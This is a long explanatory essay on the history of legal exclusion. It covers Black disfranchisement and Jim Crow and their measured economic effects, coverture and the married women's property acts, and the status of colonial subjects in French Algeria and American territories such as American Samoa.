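For a decade after 1867, Black men in the South voted in large numbers and held public office under the protection of federal troops. The troops withdrew in 1877. White southerners then used violence and fraud, and later law, to stop Black men from voting. In Louisiana, about 130,000 Black men were registered to vote in 1896. The state adopted a new constitution in 1898, with property and literacy tests and an exemption for men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867. By 1904, fewer than 1,400 Black men were registered.

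Disfranchisement made other restrictions easier to pass, since legislators no longer needed Black votes. *Jim Crow* laws segregated schools, transport and hospitals. Some served the same purposes as the Black Codes by punishing unemployment, penalising employers who hired away another man's workers, and keeping out recruiters from other states. Throughout this period, Black southerners were citizens under the Fourteenth Amendment and counted in full when seats in Congress were apportioned, but in most places they had no say in electing its members.

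The Voting Rights Act of 1965 targeted the methods states had used to keep Black citizens from voting. It suspended literacy tests in places that had used them and had low registration or turnout in 1964. The federal government could send officials to register voters there, and those places needed federal approval to change their election rules. A state could therefore no longer replace a banned device with a new one and wait for the next lawsuit. In Mississippi, Black registration rose from about 7 per cent of adults to about 60 per cent within three years. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed approval, which ended the requirement in practice.

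Black southerners therefore waited ninety-seven years after the Fourteenth Amendment for a law that reliably protected their vote. Section 2 of the amendment could have put pressure on the states much sooner, but a Congress unwilling to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment might not have enforced a milder rule either.

### Measuring what followed abolition

The long delay makes it hard to say how much of the later disadvantage came from slavery and how much from what states did to people after freeing them. *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress after Slavery* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2024) separates the two by comparing Black families who were free before the Civil War with those enslaved until the war ended.

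Among Black Americans, the censuses of 1850 and 1860 listed only free people by name. Althoff and Reichardt linked men in later censuses to their fathers and grandfathers by name, year of birth and state of birth. If they could trace a family to one of the two earlier censuses, or to a birth in a state that had already abolished slavery, they classed it as free before the Civil War. Their 1940 sample had 9,325 descendants of free families and 155,813 descendants of families enslaved until 1865, all men aged 20 to 54. They could not follow women, who usually changed their surnames when they married.

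In 1940 the descendants of the families freed last had 1.6 fewer years of schooling, compared with an average of six years for the whole sample. They earned $146 less in yearly wages, compared with an average of $381, and were 7 percentage points less likely to own a home. The schooling gap was 42 per cent as large as the one between Black and white men.

For 2023 the researchers used surnames to estimate which families had been enslaved until the war. Du Bois, for example, was fairly common among free Black families in 1860 but only a tenth as common in the 1870 census, which also included newly freed people, while Freedman did not appear until 1870. They matched these patterns to a credit bureau's records and found that predicted incomes were about $12,500 a year lower among descendants of the families enslaved until the war. This is weaker evidence than the 1940 result because the bureau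 estimated both income and race.

The gap in 1940 almost disappeared when Althoff and Reichardt compared families whose ancestors came from the same state. The families freed last had been concentrated in the Deep South, where Jim Crow was harshest, and the researchers conclude that this is why the gap lasted. They tested the idea by comparing families freed on opposite sides of a state border, who should have been much alike in 1865 because enslaved people had not chosen where they lived. By 1940 the descendants of people freed in Louisiana had 1.2 fewer years of schooling than the descendants of people freed a few miles away in Texas. At the borders where the two states' Jim Crow regimes differed most, the average gap was 0.6 years.

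Black literacy was about equal on both sides of these borders in 1870, began to diverge in 1880, and differed by almost five percentage points in 1900, which fits the timing of the laws. White families on the side with harsher laws had no such loss, and the richest tenth of them did better there. This is fairly direct evidence that the richest white families gained from the laws, although wealthy landowners were not the only people who voted for them.

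The findings are somewhat uncertain, partly because the researchers could link only about one family in ten from 1870 to a descendant in 1940. Their main index of how harsh each state was also includes the share of its people enslaved in 1860, so it measures slavery as much as Jim Crow. A second index without that share gave similar results, but the two indexes are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell from the study which laws did the harm. Education laws are the most likely cause. A third of the more than 800 Jim Crow laws the researchers collected concerned education, and the quality of Black schools dropped sharply across the border into harsher states.

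The border figures also understate the harm, because every southern state had some version of Jim Crow and the comparison measures only the difference between harsher and less harsh regimes. The gap between the two groups of families likewise leaves out the harm from slavery and discrimination that both groups suffered.

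## Married women under coverture

*Coverture* was the common-law rule that largely absorbed a wife's legal identity into her husband's, whether she was rich or poor. A woman freed from slavery in 1865 could at last legally marry, but if her state still followed English common law, her husband then gained the right to her wages.

*Commentaries on the Laws of England*, by the English jurist William Blackstone, contains the 1765 account of coverture that lawyers quoted for more than a century. Blackstone wrote that husband and wife were "one person in law" and that marriage suspended the wife's legal existence, or at least merged it into her husband's. The National Constitution Center notes that early American treatise writers copied whole sections of the book, and that Blackstone's version of coverture passed from there into state law and local practice.

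### What a wife lost and kept

Marriage changed both personal and property rights, but Blackstone's chapter on husband and wife, reproduced in the transcript *Blackstone ss44* (2008), covers only personal rights. Suppose Hannah, an English baker who owns her shop, marries a carter named Thomas in 1765.

- Her cash, ovens and furniture become his, and he can sell them or leave them to someone else. Money that customers owe her becomes his once he collects it.
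- The shop itself remains hers, but Thomas manages it and takes any rent during the marriage. To sell it for good he needs her agreement, and a judge has to question her alone to make sure that he has not forced her.
- Whatever she earns by baking belongs to Thomas.
- If a miller cheats her, she can sue only with Thomas's agreement and in both their names. If the miller sues her, he has to sue Thomas too.
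- Thomas has to pay the debts she ran up before the wedding.

As a single woman, Hannah had nearly the same economic rights as a man, although she could not vote. Once she married Thomas, the two could not make a contract with each other, and most agreements they had made while single lapsed. Neither could give evidence for or against the other in court unless one had attacked the other. Thomas alone had legal authority over their children.

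Blackstone wrote that under "the old law" a husband could give his wife "moderate correction", as he could his servants and children, because he had to answer for her misbehaviour. Judges had begun to doubt this power a century earlier, in the reign of Charles II, and a wife could now ask a court to bind her husband to keep the peace. But Blackstone added that "the lower rank of people" still claimed the power, and that courts still let a husband confine his wife for gross misbehaviour.

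Wives kept some important incidents of legal personhood. A man who killed his wife committed murder, though until 1828 a wife who killed her husband committed petty treason, a graver crime. Courts tried and punished wives for their own offences. They excused some felonies that a wife committed under her husband's coercion, but never treason or murder. A widow regained full control of her property and could contract and sue alone. So could a wife whose husband was banished, because the law treated him as dead. The cluster theory of personhood, on which a wife held some incidents and lacked others, describes her position better than the idea that her legal existence was suspended.

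### Separate estates, traders and necessaries

Rich families could avoid much of the effect of coverture. England's Court of Chancery applied *equity*, a body of rules that softened the common law, and would enforce a trust for a wife's "separate use". A father might give £5,000 to trustees and instruct them to pay the income to his daughter. At common law the money belonged to the trustees, so her husband had no claim to it, and Chancery would make the trustees pay her. Many trusts also barred her from selling the property or borrowing against its future income, which limited her control but protected her from a husband who might bully or charm her into giving it up.

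The American historian Mary Beard (1946), in *Woman as a Force in History*, complained that law students who learned from Blackstone could happily neglect what equity added. She was right that his chapter is incomplete. But the economist Zorina Khan (1996), in *Married Women's Property Laws and Female Commercial Activity*, notes that in the United States equity helped only a small class, mainly the daughters of wealthy parents. A trust required property worth protecting and a lawyer to draft it, and Hannah could hardly have paid for one out of her future wages.

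A second exception let some wives trade as if they were single. South Carolina's assembly extended it in 1744 because some married traders had run up debts and then escaped their creditors by pointing out that they were married. From then on such traders could sue and creditors could sue them. Creditors had good reason to want this change, since 40 per cent of the lawsuits involving married women that Khan found for the decades before 1830 concerned fraud or creditors.

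The third exception helped poorer wives more often. A husband had to provide his wife with necessaries, such as food and clothing, and if she bought them on credit he had to pay. He owed nothing for luxuries, and nothing at all if she had left him to live with another man, at least when the shopkeeper knew about it. Since a wife couldn't sue her husband for support at common law, she needed a shopkeeper willing to give her credit and risk having to sue him.

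For a long time these exceptions helped to preserve the rule, because they helped wealthy fathers and creditors, who were better placed than most wives to press for a change in the law. Everyone else stayed under the ordinary rule. The separate estate later made reform easier, because legislators who wanted to let all wives own property could adopt an arrangement that courts had enforced for generations.

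### Unity, protection and consent

Defenders of coverture gave three main reasons for it: husband and wife were one, the rules protected her, and she had agreed to them.

Blackstone's own chapter contains evidence against the first. He reported that Roman law treated husband and wife as two people with separate estates and debts, and that English church courts let a wife sue alone. Christian marriage therefore did not require the couple to be one legal person. He also explained some of the rules by saying that the law regarded the wife as "inferior to him, and acting by his compulsion", which implies two people, since one person cannot compel himself.

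By the nineteenth century, defenders of coverture relied less on the fiction than on the worry that wives with money would leave. In *Cole v. Van Riper*, an Illinois court thought that a wife who controlled her property as a single woman did would be practically free to end the marriage. In 1868 a *Times* editorial asked what would stop a wife with her own earnings "from going where she likes and doing what she pleases". The philosopher John Stuart Mill answered the general argument in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), observing that business partners also had to make decisions together, yet nobody thought the law had to put one in complete control of the other.

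The second reason was protection. Blackstone concluded that the wife's disabilities were mostly for her benefit, "so great a favourite is the female sex of the laws of England". This was partly true of the husband's duty to pay her debts. But the law did not protect the writer Caroline Norton, whose husband kept their three sons from her after they separated and claimed the money she earned from her books. In 1855 she published a protest addressed to Queen Victoria. Mill answered the protection argument by saying that lawmakers had to write marriage law for bad husbands as well as good ones.

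The argument from consent is harder to answer, because marriage did require consent and a woman could keep her rights by staying single. But only 7.3 per cent of American women born in the late 1840s never married. Mill called the choice Hobson's choice, since society gave most women no other respectable way to live. The Irish writer William Thompson had already argued in 1825 that marriage was a poor contract if the parties could not negotiate its terms. At their wedding in 1855, the American campaigners Lucy Stone and Henry Blackwell read out a protest against the husband's legal powers. A settlement could have protected Stone's property, but no private agreement could have removed all those powers.

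A couple also gave their consent only once, at the wedding, for the rest of their life together. In Blackstone's England a girl could marry at twelve with her parents' permission, and only an act of Parliament could end a valid marriage and leave the parties free to remarry.

### The property acts

Legislators first sought to protect wives' property from their husbands' creditors. Mississippi's act of 1839, often called the first American married women's property act, protected slaves that a white wife owned from seizure for her husband's debts, but left them under his control. Khan explains that such laws aimed to save family assets in the depression after the financial panic of 1837. Tennessee had passed a debt-relief law for wives' property in 1825 and Arkansas in 1835, so whether Mississippi came first depends on which laws count as married women's property acts.

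These laws let a couple move their assets into the wife's name and leave lenders with nothing to seize, while the wife could not make a binding contract. A Pennsylvania court later described tradesmen who needed "a skillful lawyer" to recover even a small bill from a married woman. Lawmakers dealt with this by giving wives control of their property as well as title to it.

New York expanded wives' rights in stages over 15 years. In 1845 its legislature let a married inventor hold her patent as if she were single, when women in the state had received only ten patents. An 1848 act let all wives own property separately from their husbands, and an 1860 act let them trade, make sales and keep their earnings. Most other states followed between the 1860s and the 1880s. Because judges did not want marriage to become a market relationship, they often held that the new laws did not cover work a wife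 did at home or for the family.

Southern states moved more slowly. Florida passed no effective property law for wives in the nineteenth century, but it did extend its arson law to wives who burned their husbands' property. Georgia did not let wives keep their earnings until 1943.

In England, reform began with an 1839 act that let separated mothers ask a court for custody of children under seven. The Matrimonial Causes Act of 1857 moved divorce from Parliament to a court and gave divorced women the legal standing of single women, though a wife, unlike a husband, had to prove more than adultery to get a divorce. The Married Women's Property Act of 1870 let wives keep their wages, savings and small legacies. Under the 1882 act, a woman who married after it took effect kept everything she owned and could make contracts and sue in her own name. In 1891, after a man in Lancashire seized his wife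 outside a church and locked her in his house, the Court of Appeal ruled that a husband had no right to confine his wife.

Hannah's great-granddaughter could therefore have kept her bakery and its profits. But no single measure repealed coverture the way the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery, and several of a husband's powers survived for another century.

### What the property acts left

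Congress even added a legal disability in 1907 by making an American woman who married a foreigner take his nationality. It began to repeal the rule in 1922.

Long after married women could legally sign for a loan, American lenders often ignored their income or insisted on their husbands' signatures. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal to refuse credit because of sex or marital status. This protection was separate from the power to contract, since a bank could refuse to deal with someone whose contracts were valid.

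*Kirchberg v. Feenstra* (1981) concerned a husband's control of shared property. Harold Feenstra of Louisiana hired a lawyer after his wife Joan accused him of molesting their daughter, and he paid with a note secured by a mortgage on their jointly owned house. Joan did not know about the mortgage, and Harold did not need her signature because Louisiana law had made the husband "head and master" of the couple's common property. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the rule violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Louisiana's marriage law came from continental Europe and had never merged husband and wife into one person. But it gave the husband control of the property they owned together, so a wife there could be as powerless as one under the common law.

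The last of a husband's powers to go in England was the power to have sex with his wife without her consent. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice, had written that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife because, by marrying him, she had given consent she could not withdraw. In 1989 a man known in the law reports as R broke into the house of his wife's parents, where she had gone to live after leaving him, and tried to force her to have sex. His lawyers relied on Hale. In *R v R* (1991) the House of Lords rejected the exemption and upheld his conviction for attempted rape. Lord Keith wrote that marriage was now a partnership of equals, and that it was unacceptable to treat a wife as having consented in advance to sex in all circumstances. By 1993 every American state had made rape in marriage a crime in some form.

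### Why men voted for the acts

American and English wives gained most of their property rights decades before they could vote. Only men sat in the legislatures that passed the married women's property acts, and except in a few western states, only men elected them. The simplest explanation is that husbands wanted to protect property from their creditors, which they could do if their wives owned it.

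*Limited liability and investment* (Koudijs and Salisbury, 2020) examines how protecting a wife's property from creditors affected families. It uses southern laws of the 1840s that covered only new marriages, comparing couples in the same state who married before and after the change. The laws could affect a family's borrowing in two ways. Suppose a couple has $10,000, of which $2,000 came from the wife. Once her share is safe, the family can take a risk without fearing total ruin, and lenders still have $8,000 to seize. If $8,000 came from her instead, lenders can seize only $2,000 and will lend much less. Consistent with this reasoning, investment rose among couples whose property came mostly from the husband and fell where it came mostly from the wife.

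Couples who married after the laws passed may have differed in other ways, since the laws could also affect who married whom. The study measures the laws' effects, which are only indirect evidence of why legislators passed them. But the laws are hard to see as a grant of independence to wives. In an earlier draft, *Marrying for Money*, Koudijs and Salisbury (2015) stress that the laws gave a wife no control over the property they protected.

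Protection from creditors could also encourage recklessness. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a new property law borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest for managers with rich wives. The study found no sign that firms in the affected counties invested more.

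This explanation works best for the early acts. It does less to explain why men later gave wives control of property and wages. Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, propose that men disliked the idea of their own wives having rights but gained when other men's wives had them. In their model each adult's well-being is:

log(own consumption) + σ × log(spouse's consumption) + δ × log(number of children) + γ × (average well-being of the children)

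People give their spouse's consumption a weight σ below 1, so they care about it less than their own. Mothers care more than fathers about how well their children do, so they have a higher γ. Men vote on whether husbands decide everything or couples decide jointly with equal weight.

In the paper's numerical example (σ = 0.66), a husband in sole control gives his wife 66 pence for every pound he spends on himself, so he keeps about 60 per cent of what the couple consumes. When they share power, his share falls to half. The couple also spends more on schooling, because the weight given to the children's future rises from his 0.4 to 0.425, the average of his weight and her 0.45.

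A man gains if other families share power between husband and wife. His daughters will have more say in their marriages, and his grandchildren will get more schooling than his sons-in-law would have chosen. His children will also find better-educated people to marry. These gains grow as education becomes more valuable. In the example, the return to education rises with each generation. Parents begin to pay for schooling in the fourth generation, and men vote to share power in the sixth.

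Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare and that children gain from marrying educated people. If either assumption were false, a higher return to education would not change any man's vote. The first has some support, since they cite several studies showing that mothers who control money spend more of it on children. The second is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that nineteenth-century voters reasoned that way.

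The timing broadly fits. American women had almost seven children each in 1800 and about 3.5 by 1900, while primary school enrolment rose from under half of children in 1840 to nearly all. In England, school attendance among children aged five to fourteen rose from under 10 per cent in 1850 to about 70 per cent by the end of the century. Much else changed in those decades, including cities, incomes and the women's movement, so the timing cannot establish the cause.

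Doepke and Tertilt also found that, among articles in the London *Times* that mentioned women's rights, the share that also mentioned education rose from 23 per cent in 1840–1869 to 41 per cent in 1870–1899, though they warn that many of these articles mentioned women's rights only in passing. A New York merchant told a parliamentary committee in 1868 that women had become keener to educate their children since his state's reforms. But Doepke and Tertilt acknowledge that much of the debate concerned the wives of drunken or spendthrift husbands, whereas in the model every family gains. They also date the first property law to Maine in 1844, which leaves out the debtor laws that the creditor explanation accounts for, so the two explanations seem to fit different stages of reform.

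In 1890 fewer than 5 per cent of American wives were in the paid labour force, and Roberts (2006), whom Doepke and Tertilt cite, found that more women worked in states without the new laws. Both findings count against some economists' alternative explanation, that men shared power because wives were going out to work. Doepke and Tertilt's model leaves out the women who campaigned and petitioned for the acts, so it cannot show how much they mattered.

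### Patents by women

Khan asked whether the married women's property acts changed what women did. Inventions were a good test because a wife under coverture could invent something but be unable to license it or keep the profits. Khan collected 4,198 US patents granted to women, most of them American, between 1790 and early 1895. Only 72 came before 1860, and 1,419 came after 1889.

She sorted the states by whether they had yet passed a law giving wives control of property. The figures are patents per million women in each decade.

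| State's position | 1870s | 1880s | 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No property law yet | 16.1 | 36.2 | 53.1 |
| Passed one that decade | 22.4 | 48.1 | n/a |
| Passed one earlier | 59.1 | 54.9 | 80.0 |

Patenting rose everywhere, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of states that reformed early. Khan therefore controlled for the general rise, for the South and for states where couples owned property jointly. States without a law still had clearly lower patenting rates. The extra gain in states with older laws was weaker, and it was no longer statistically reliable once she gave populous states more weight. Joint ownership under the husband's control brought no advantage, which suggests that control mattered more than title. Laws that let wives trade on their own account were also associated with more patents per inventor, while property laws were not.

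The largest gap in the evidence is marital status, which Khan could trace for only some of the women. She therefore could not test whether wives responded more than single women and widows, whom the acts should hardly have affected. The same states may simply have become friendlier to women's work of all kinds. Khan thinks this unlikely because patenting rose much more after reform in the biggest cities than in medium-sized ones, where attitudes were probably similar.

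*Fetter v. Newhall*, an 1883 case, shows how the acts could matter to an inventor. The defendant, who had copied a patented screw, argued that Mary Fetter could not have transferred the patent to her company because she was married. Judge Wheeler rejected the argument because New York's statutes allowed wives to make such transfers.

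## Colonial subjects of France and the United States

A *colonial subject* lived under a state's sovereignty and owed it allegiance, but lacked the rights of its citizens. France held most of Algeria's population in this position from the conquest until 1946. The United States still has a milder version in American Samoa, a group of Pacific islands whose people are American nationals but not citizens.

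### The decree of 1865

French troops took Algiers in 1830, and their commander promised in the terms of surrender to respect the inhabitants' freedom and religion. France annexed the country four years later. The French Civil Code gave civil rights to anyone who was French, but Weil (2003), in *Le statut des musulmans en Algérie coloniale*, explains that annexation separated French nationality from these rights. French judges reasoned that Algeria's Muslims and Jews must be French because no other state could now claim them. They still had neither the civil nor the political rights of French people.

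Napoleon III confirmed this position by decree on 14 July 1865. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Statut civil de droit local des musulmans d'Algérie et citoyenneté française* (2012), a file of documents from France's constitutional court, reprints the first article. A Muslim native was French but remained under Muslim law. He could join the army and take government jobs in Algeria. He could also apply for the rights of a citizen, and if the state granted them, French civil law would then govern him. Jews could apply on the same terms.

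Applicants could remain Muslim, but they had to give up their *personal law*, the religious rules on marriage, divorce, parentage and inheritance, wherever it conflicted with the Civil Code. That meant giving up polygamy, a father's power to marry off his child, a husband's power to end a marriage at will, male heirs' larger share of an inheritance, and a rule that could make a man the legal father of a child born up to five years after the marriage ended.

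An Algerian who accepted all this still had no right to citizenship. He had to file eight documents, including a certificate of good character, and officials investigated his morals, his past and his family. The prefect and the governor gave their opinions, and the file went to Paris. If the application succeeded, the head of state signed a decree. In France's small Indian territories, however, adults could become citizens from 1881 by declaring that they gave up their personal law.

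Local officials in Algeria also discouraged people from applying. In September 1871 groups of Kabyles, Berbers from the mountains east of Algiers, came to the port of Bougie to start the paperwork. According to a former deputy for Algiers, the army jailed the most influential of them and sent horsemen to tell others to stay home, though 82 still registered. A later writer heard of a magistrate's office in the same region where 72 applications had gone untouched for two to four years.

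Between 1865 and 1915, 2,396 Algerian Muslims became French citizens, out of a Muslim population of about three million at the start. Most were soldiers, officials or converts to Catholicism. The usual explanation for the low number is that Muslims did not want to give up their personal law, as citizenship required. Weil thinks this is incomplete, since officials obstructed applicants and, after 1899, sometimes rejected half or more of the applications they registered. We don't know how many would have applied under an easier procedure. But the French state chose to set this requirement and did not impose it everywhere. Natives of four towns in Senegal and five in India could vote while keeping their personal law.

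The treatment of converts suggests that descent mattered more than religious practice. A Muslim who became a Catholic remained a native subject until the government naturalised him. In 1903 the appeal court in Algiers held that the word "Muslim" was not purely religious and covered everyone of Muslim origin who had not gained citizenship. Virginia's assembly had similarly ruled in 1667 that baptism did not free a slave. *Legislating for inequality in Algeria* (1988) opens with a French writer's remark that people in France must find it unbelievable that religion still decided which law applied to whom in the twentieth century, but a convert's legal status did not change with his religion.

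Europeans had an easier route to full standing. From 1889, a child born in Algeria to Spanish or Italian immigrants became French on reaching adulthood unless he declined. Algeria's settler deputies made sure the law left Muslims out. A Muslim whose family had always lived in Algeria was already officially French but still had to apply for full standing.

### The native code

The *native code* (*code de l'indigénat*) punished Muslims for acts that were not offences under French law. Officials listed 27 such acts in 1874, and lawmakers codified the rules in 1881. A Muslim could not hold a meeting without permission, leave his district without a travel permit, behave disrespectfully, or speak offensively about an official, even one who was off duty. He also could not take a complaint back to an official who had already dealt with it.

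The penalties were fines, internment and the seizure of property. The authorities could fine an entire tribe or village for a forest fire. A justice of the peace decided these cases in communes with full French municipal government, but the local administrator decided them in *mixed communes*, where few Europeans lived. The official who received people's complaints there could therefore also punish them for making the same complaint again.

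Albin Rozet, a deputy who campaigned for Algerian Muslims, introduced a bill to abolish internment and the administrators' disciplinary powers, according to *Société colonisée et droit colonial*. In March 1914 a Senate committee approved a bill to prolong the administrators' power to punish (Sénat, *Commission chargée de l'examen du projet de loi*, 1914).

Muslims had little chance of changing these rules through elections. After 1884 they could hold at most a quarter of the seats on a municipal council, and never more than six, even in Algiers, which had forty councillors. Their councillors could no longer vote for the mayor. The assembly that voted on Algeria's budget from 1898 had 48 members representing 630,000 Europeans and 21 representing 3.6 million Muslims.

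### Citizenship given and taken back

On 24 October 1870, weeks after the Prussians had captured Napoleon III, France's provisional government made most Algerian Jews citizens. The measure was called the *Crémieux decree* after the justice minister, Adolphe Crémieux, who had long defended Jewish rights. Algerian Jews had sent Napoleon a petition with 10,000 signatures in 1865, and the three provincial councils, which included both settlers and Muslims, had supported the idea every year until 1869. An earlier draft would have let people opt out within a year, but the governor, Mac-Mahon, preferred a compulsory grant. The decree added about 35,000 citizens to a French population of some 90,000. Like Caracalla's grant of AD 212, it required no application, but it excluded the Muslim majority.

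The new citizens' position was insecure from the start. In July 1871 Jewish voters in Algiers overwhelmingly opposed a conservative candidate, and within two weeks the government in Paris proposed repealing the decree. Crémieux secured a compromise that kept the decree in force for families already living in Algeria when France conquered it. Jews in the M'zab, a Saharan region that France annexed in 1882, remained native subjects. As late as July 1961, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la constitution de l'état civil des Français* (1961) was bringing Jews who still had a separate personal status under ordinary civil law.

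The Vichy government, which ruled France in collaboration with Germany after the defeat of 1940, repealed the decree on 7 October of that year. More than 100,000 people lost their citizenship. Vichy gave Jews the same restricted political rights as Muslims, with exceptions for decorated soldiers, but kept them under French civil law. This undercut the official reason for excluding Muslims, that citizens had to live under the Civil Code, because Algerian Jews had done so for seventy years and still lost the vote. Days later Vichy also barred them from the individual route to citizenship that was open to Muslims.

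American and British troops landed in Algeria in November 1942, but their arrival did not restore the Crémieux decree. General Henri Giraud, who took charge of French North Africa, cancelled Vichy's racial laws in March 1943 but repealed the decree again. He said it had discriminated between Muslims and Jews, though making Muslims citizens would also have ended that discrimination. The French Committee of National Liberation, the provisional authority in Algiers, restored Jewish citizenship that October.

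### Muslim citizens and the two colleges

In 1912, after France opened the way to conscripting Algerian Muslims, educated Muslims there asked for full citizenship while keeping their personal law. Parliament offered something narrower in 1919. An applicant had to be at least 25, single or monogamous, settled in one commune for two years, and free of any penalty for hostility to French rule. He also had to meet one further condition, such as military service, property ownership or the ability to read and write French. By 1930, 1,547 men had applied under this law and 1,204 had succeeded. Another 760 people had used the older procedure. The law made more difference to those who remained subjects, because it gave about 425,000 Muslim men a vote in municipal elections and exempted them from the native code.

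In 1936 the left-wing government of Léon Blum proposed letting about 24,000 Muslims vote alongside Algeria's 200,000 French electors while keeping their personal law. Maurice Viollette, a former governor of Algeria, had inspired the plan. Muslim religious reformers supported it, as did Ferhat Abbas, later a leading nationalist, but the main pro-independence party did not. Settler politicians were furious. They offered to let Muslims elect ten deputies and three senators separately, because they worried most about who would choose the mayors. Viollette recalled that a tribunal had once annulled the election of a French mayor and his deputy in the town of Mekla because most of their votes came from Muslims. The plan never became law.

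The war led to the reform that Blum had failed to achieve. In March 1944 an ordinance ended the separate penalties for Muslims in Algeria and made some 60,000 Muslim men citizens without requiring them to give up their personal law. They included former officers, holders of school diplomas or certain medals, and permanent officials. These men voted with the Europeans in one body of voters, the *first college*, while the other 1.21 million Muslim men aged 21 or over formed a *second college*. In May 1946 the Lamine Guèye law, named after the Senegalese deputy who proposed it, recognised all French nationals as citizens.

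Citizenship did not bring an equal vote. From late 1946 each college elected fifteen members of the National Assembly, although non-Muslims made up about a tenth of the population (Roudaut 2013, *Les députés des départements d'Algérie sous la IVe République*). The table combines Roudaut's figures with Algerian population figures for 1954 from APHG, the French association of history and geography teachers.

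| | Population | Seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland France | 41 million | 544 | 75,000 |
| Non-Muslims in Algeria | 984,000 | 15 | 66,000 |
| Muslims in Algeria | 8.5 million | 15 | 567,000 |

Some Muslims voted in the first college, so the colleges did not match the two populations exactly. A non-Muslim in Algeria still had more than eight times the representation of a Muslim, and slightly more than someone in mainland France. The three-fifths clause had given slaveholders seats for people who could not vote. In Algeria, most Muslim men could vote, but a fixed division of seats diluted their votes.

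Fraud reduced their influence further. Roudaut doubts that the second college's deputies represented its voters, especially after the election of June 1951. In 1958, the politician Jacques Chevallier described the fear behind the system, which was that a million French people would drown among nine million Muslims in a single college.

By 1958 Algerian nationalists had been fighting for independence for more than three years. That year the French government merged the electoral colleges, let Muslim women vote and gave Muslims 46 of Algeria's 67 seats in the French National Assembly. Algeria became independent in 1962.

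The old distinction then decided who stayed French. De Félice (1966) told the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois constitutionnelles* that everyone in Algeria had been a citizen, but some had ordinary civil status and others "local-law" status. People with ordinary status kept their French nationality automatically, while most Muslims had to move to France and make a formal declaration by March 1967 to keep it.

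One man in the Conseil constitutionnel's file had joined the French army in 1942, won a medal, become an officer and served until August 1963. Two courts held that he had stopped being French on 1 January 1963 because he had never made the declaration required to keep his nationality. He argued that voting in the first college had given him ordinary civil status, but the courts treated political rights and civil status as separate.

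### Downes v. Bidwell

The United States acquired Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines after defeating Spain in 1898. Two years later Congress put a special duty on goods from Puerto Rico. Samuel Downes's company paid $659.35 in duty on a shipment of oranges to New York and sued the customs collector, George Bidwell, to get the money back. The Constitution requires duties to be "uniform throughout the United States", so the case depended on whether Puerto Rico was part of the United States.

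In *Downes v. Bidwell* (1901) the Supreme Court ruled against the company by five votes to four. The majority did not agree on a reason. Justice Edward White's opinion, which the whole court later adopted, distinguished two kinds of territory:

- In an *incorporated* territory, which Congress had made part of the nation, the Constitution applied in full.
- In an *unincorporated* territory, which the country merely owned, only its fundamental protections applied. Puerto Rico was in this class, and White called it "foreign to the United States in a domestic sense".

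Justice Henry Brown, who announced the decision, worried about governing "alien races" by Anglo-Saxon principles. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he did not think Congress could hold territories as colonies outside the Constitution. White's theory let the country keep its new possessions without promising their inhabitants citizenship or statehood.

Citizenship became a matter for Congress, which granted it to Puerto Ricans in 1917, to people in the US Virgin Islands in 1927 and to Guamanians in 1950. In a 2022 case on disability benefits in Puerto Rico, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Downes* and the related cases rested on racial stereotypes and deserved to be overruled, but the court did not overrule them.

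### American Samoa and its land

Samoan chiefs ceded the eastern islands of Samoa to the United States in 1900 and 1904, and American officials promised to respect their people's property. Congress has never made American Samoans citizens by birth. They can live and work anywhere in the country, carry American passports and serve in the armed forces. But they cannot vote in most elections outside the territory or hold public office in the states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alaska drops voter misconduct cases against American Samoans* (2026). They can apply for naturalisation, which is slow and expensive but does not require them to give up any part of Samoan law.

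John Fitisemanu, a Utah resident born in American Samoa, sued with others in 2018, arguing that American Samoa counted as part of the United States under the Fourteenth Amendment's grant of citizenship by birth. A federal judge in Utah agreed in 2019 but suspended his ruling during the appeal. In *Fitisemanu v. United States* (2021), a divided appeals court reversed the ruling. The lead opinion acknowledged the prejudice behind the 1901 doctrine but held that judges could now use it to respect Samoans' own wishes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

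American Samoa's own government and its delegate in Congress had joined the case to oppose the plaintiffs. Extended families own most of the land in common, and a chief, or *matai*, manages each family's share. Territorial law generally prevents people with less than half Samoan ancestry from acquiring such land. Samoan leaders fear that if judges used the Fourteenth Amendment to impose citizenship, other judges would use its guarantee of equal protection to strike down this ancestry rule.

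The plaintiffs answered that equal protection covers every "person", not just citizens, so citizenship would not put the land law at any new risk. The territory's High Court had already applied the equal protection test to that law in 1980 and upheld it. The Northern Mariana Islands, a Pacific territory whose people became citizens in 1986, also restrict land ownership by ancestry, and a federal appeals court allowed the restriction in 1990.

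This is a good answer to the claim that citizenship itself would endanger the land. But the 1990 ruling relied on the doctrine of unincorporated territories, and if the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine to make Samoans citizens, the land rules would lose one of their legal defences. Samoan leaders therefore have reason for caution, though the risk comes more from how a court might justify citizenship than from citizenship itself.

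### The Alaska prosecutions

A small community of American Samoans lives in Whittier, a port town southeast of Anchorage. One of them, Tupe Smith, won a seat on a regional school board in 2023. State troopers arrested her for claiming to be a citizen when she registered to vote. Prosecutors charged ten more Samoans from the town, including her husband, in 2025. *Americans by Name, Punished for Believing It* (Burness, 2026) describes a legal limbo that confuses even public officials.

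Smith said local election officials had told her to tick the box for citizens because the form had none for nationals. She knew she could not vote for president but thought she could vote locally. Prosecutors replied that the form's instructions barred non-citizens from completing it. They also noted that she had called herself a national on some applications for the state's yearly payment to residents and a citizen on others, according to Samoa News' *11 American Samoans still waiting for ruling*. Leaders in American Samoa asked Alaska to correct the registrations administratively instead of prosecuting.

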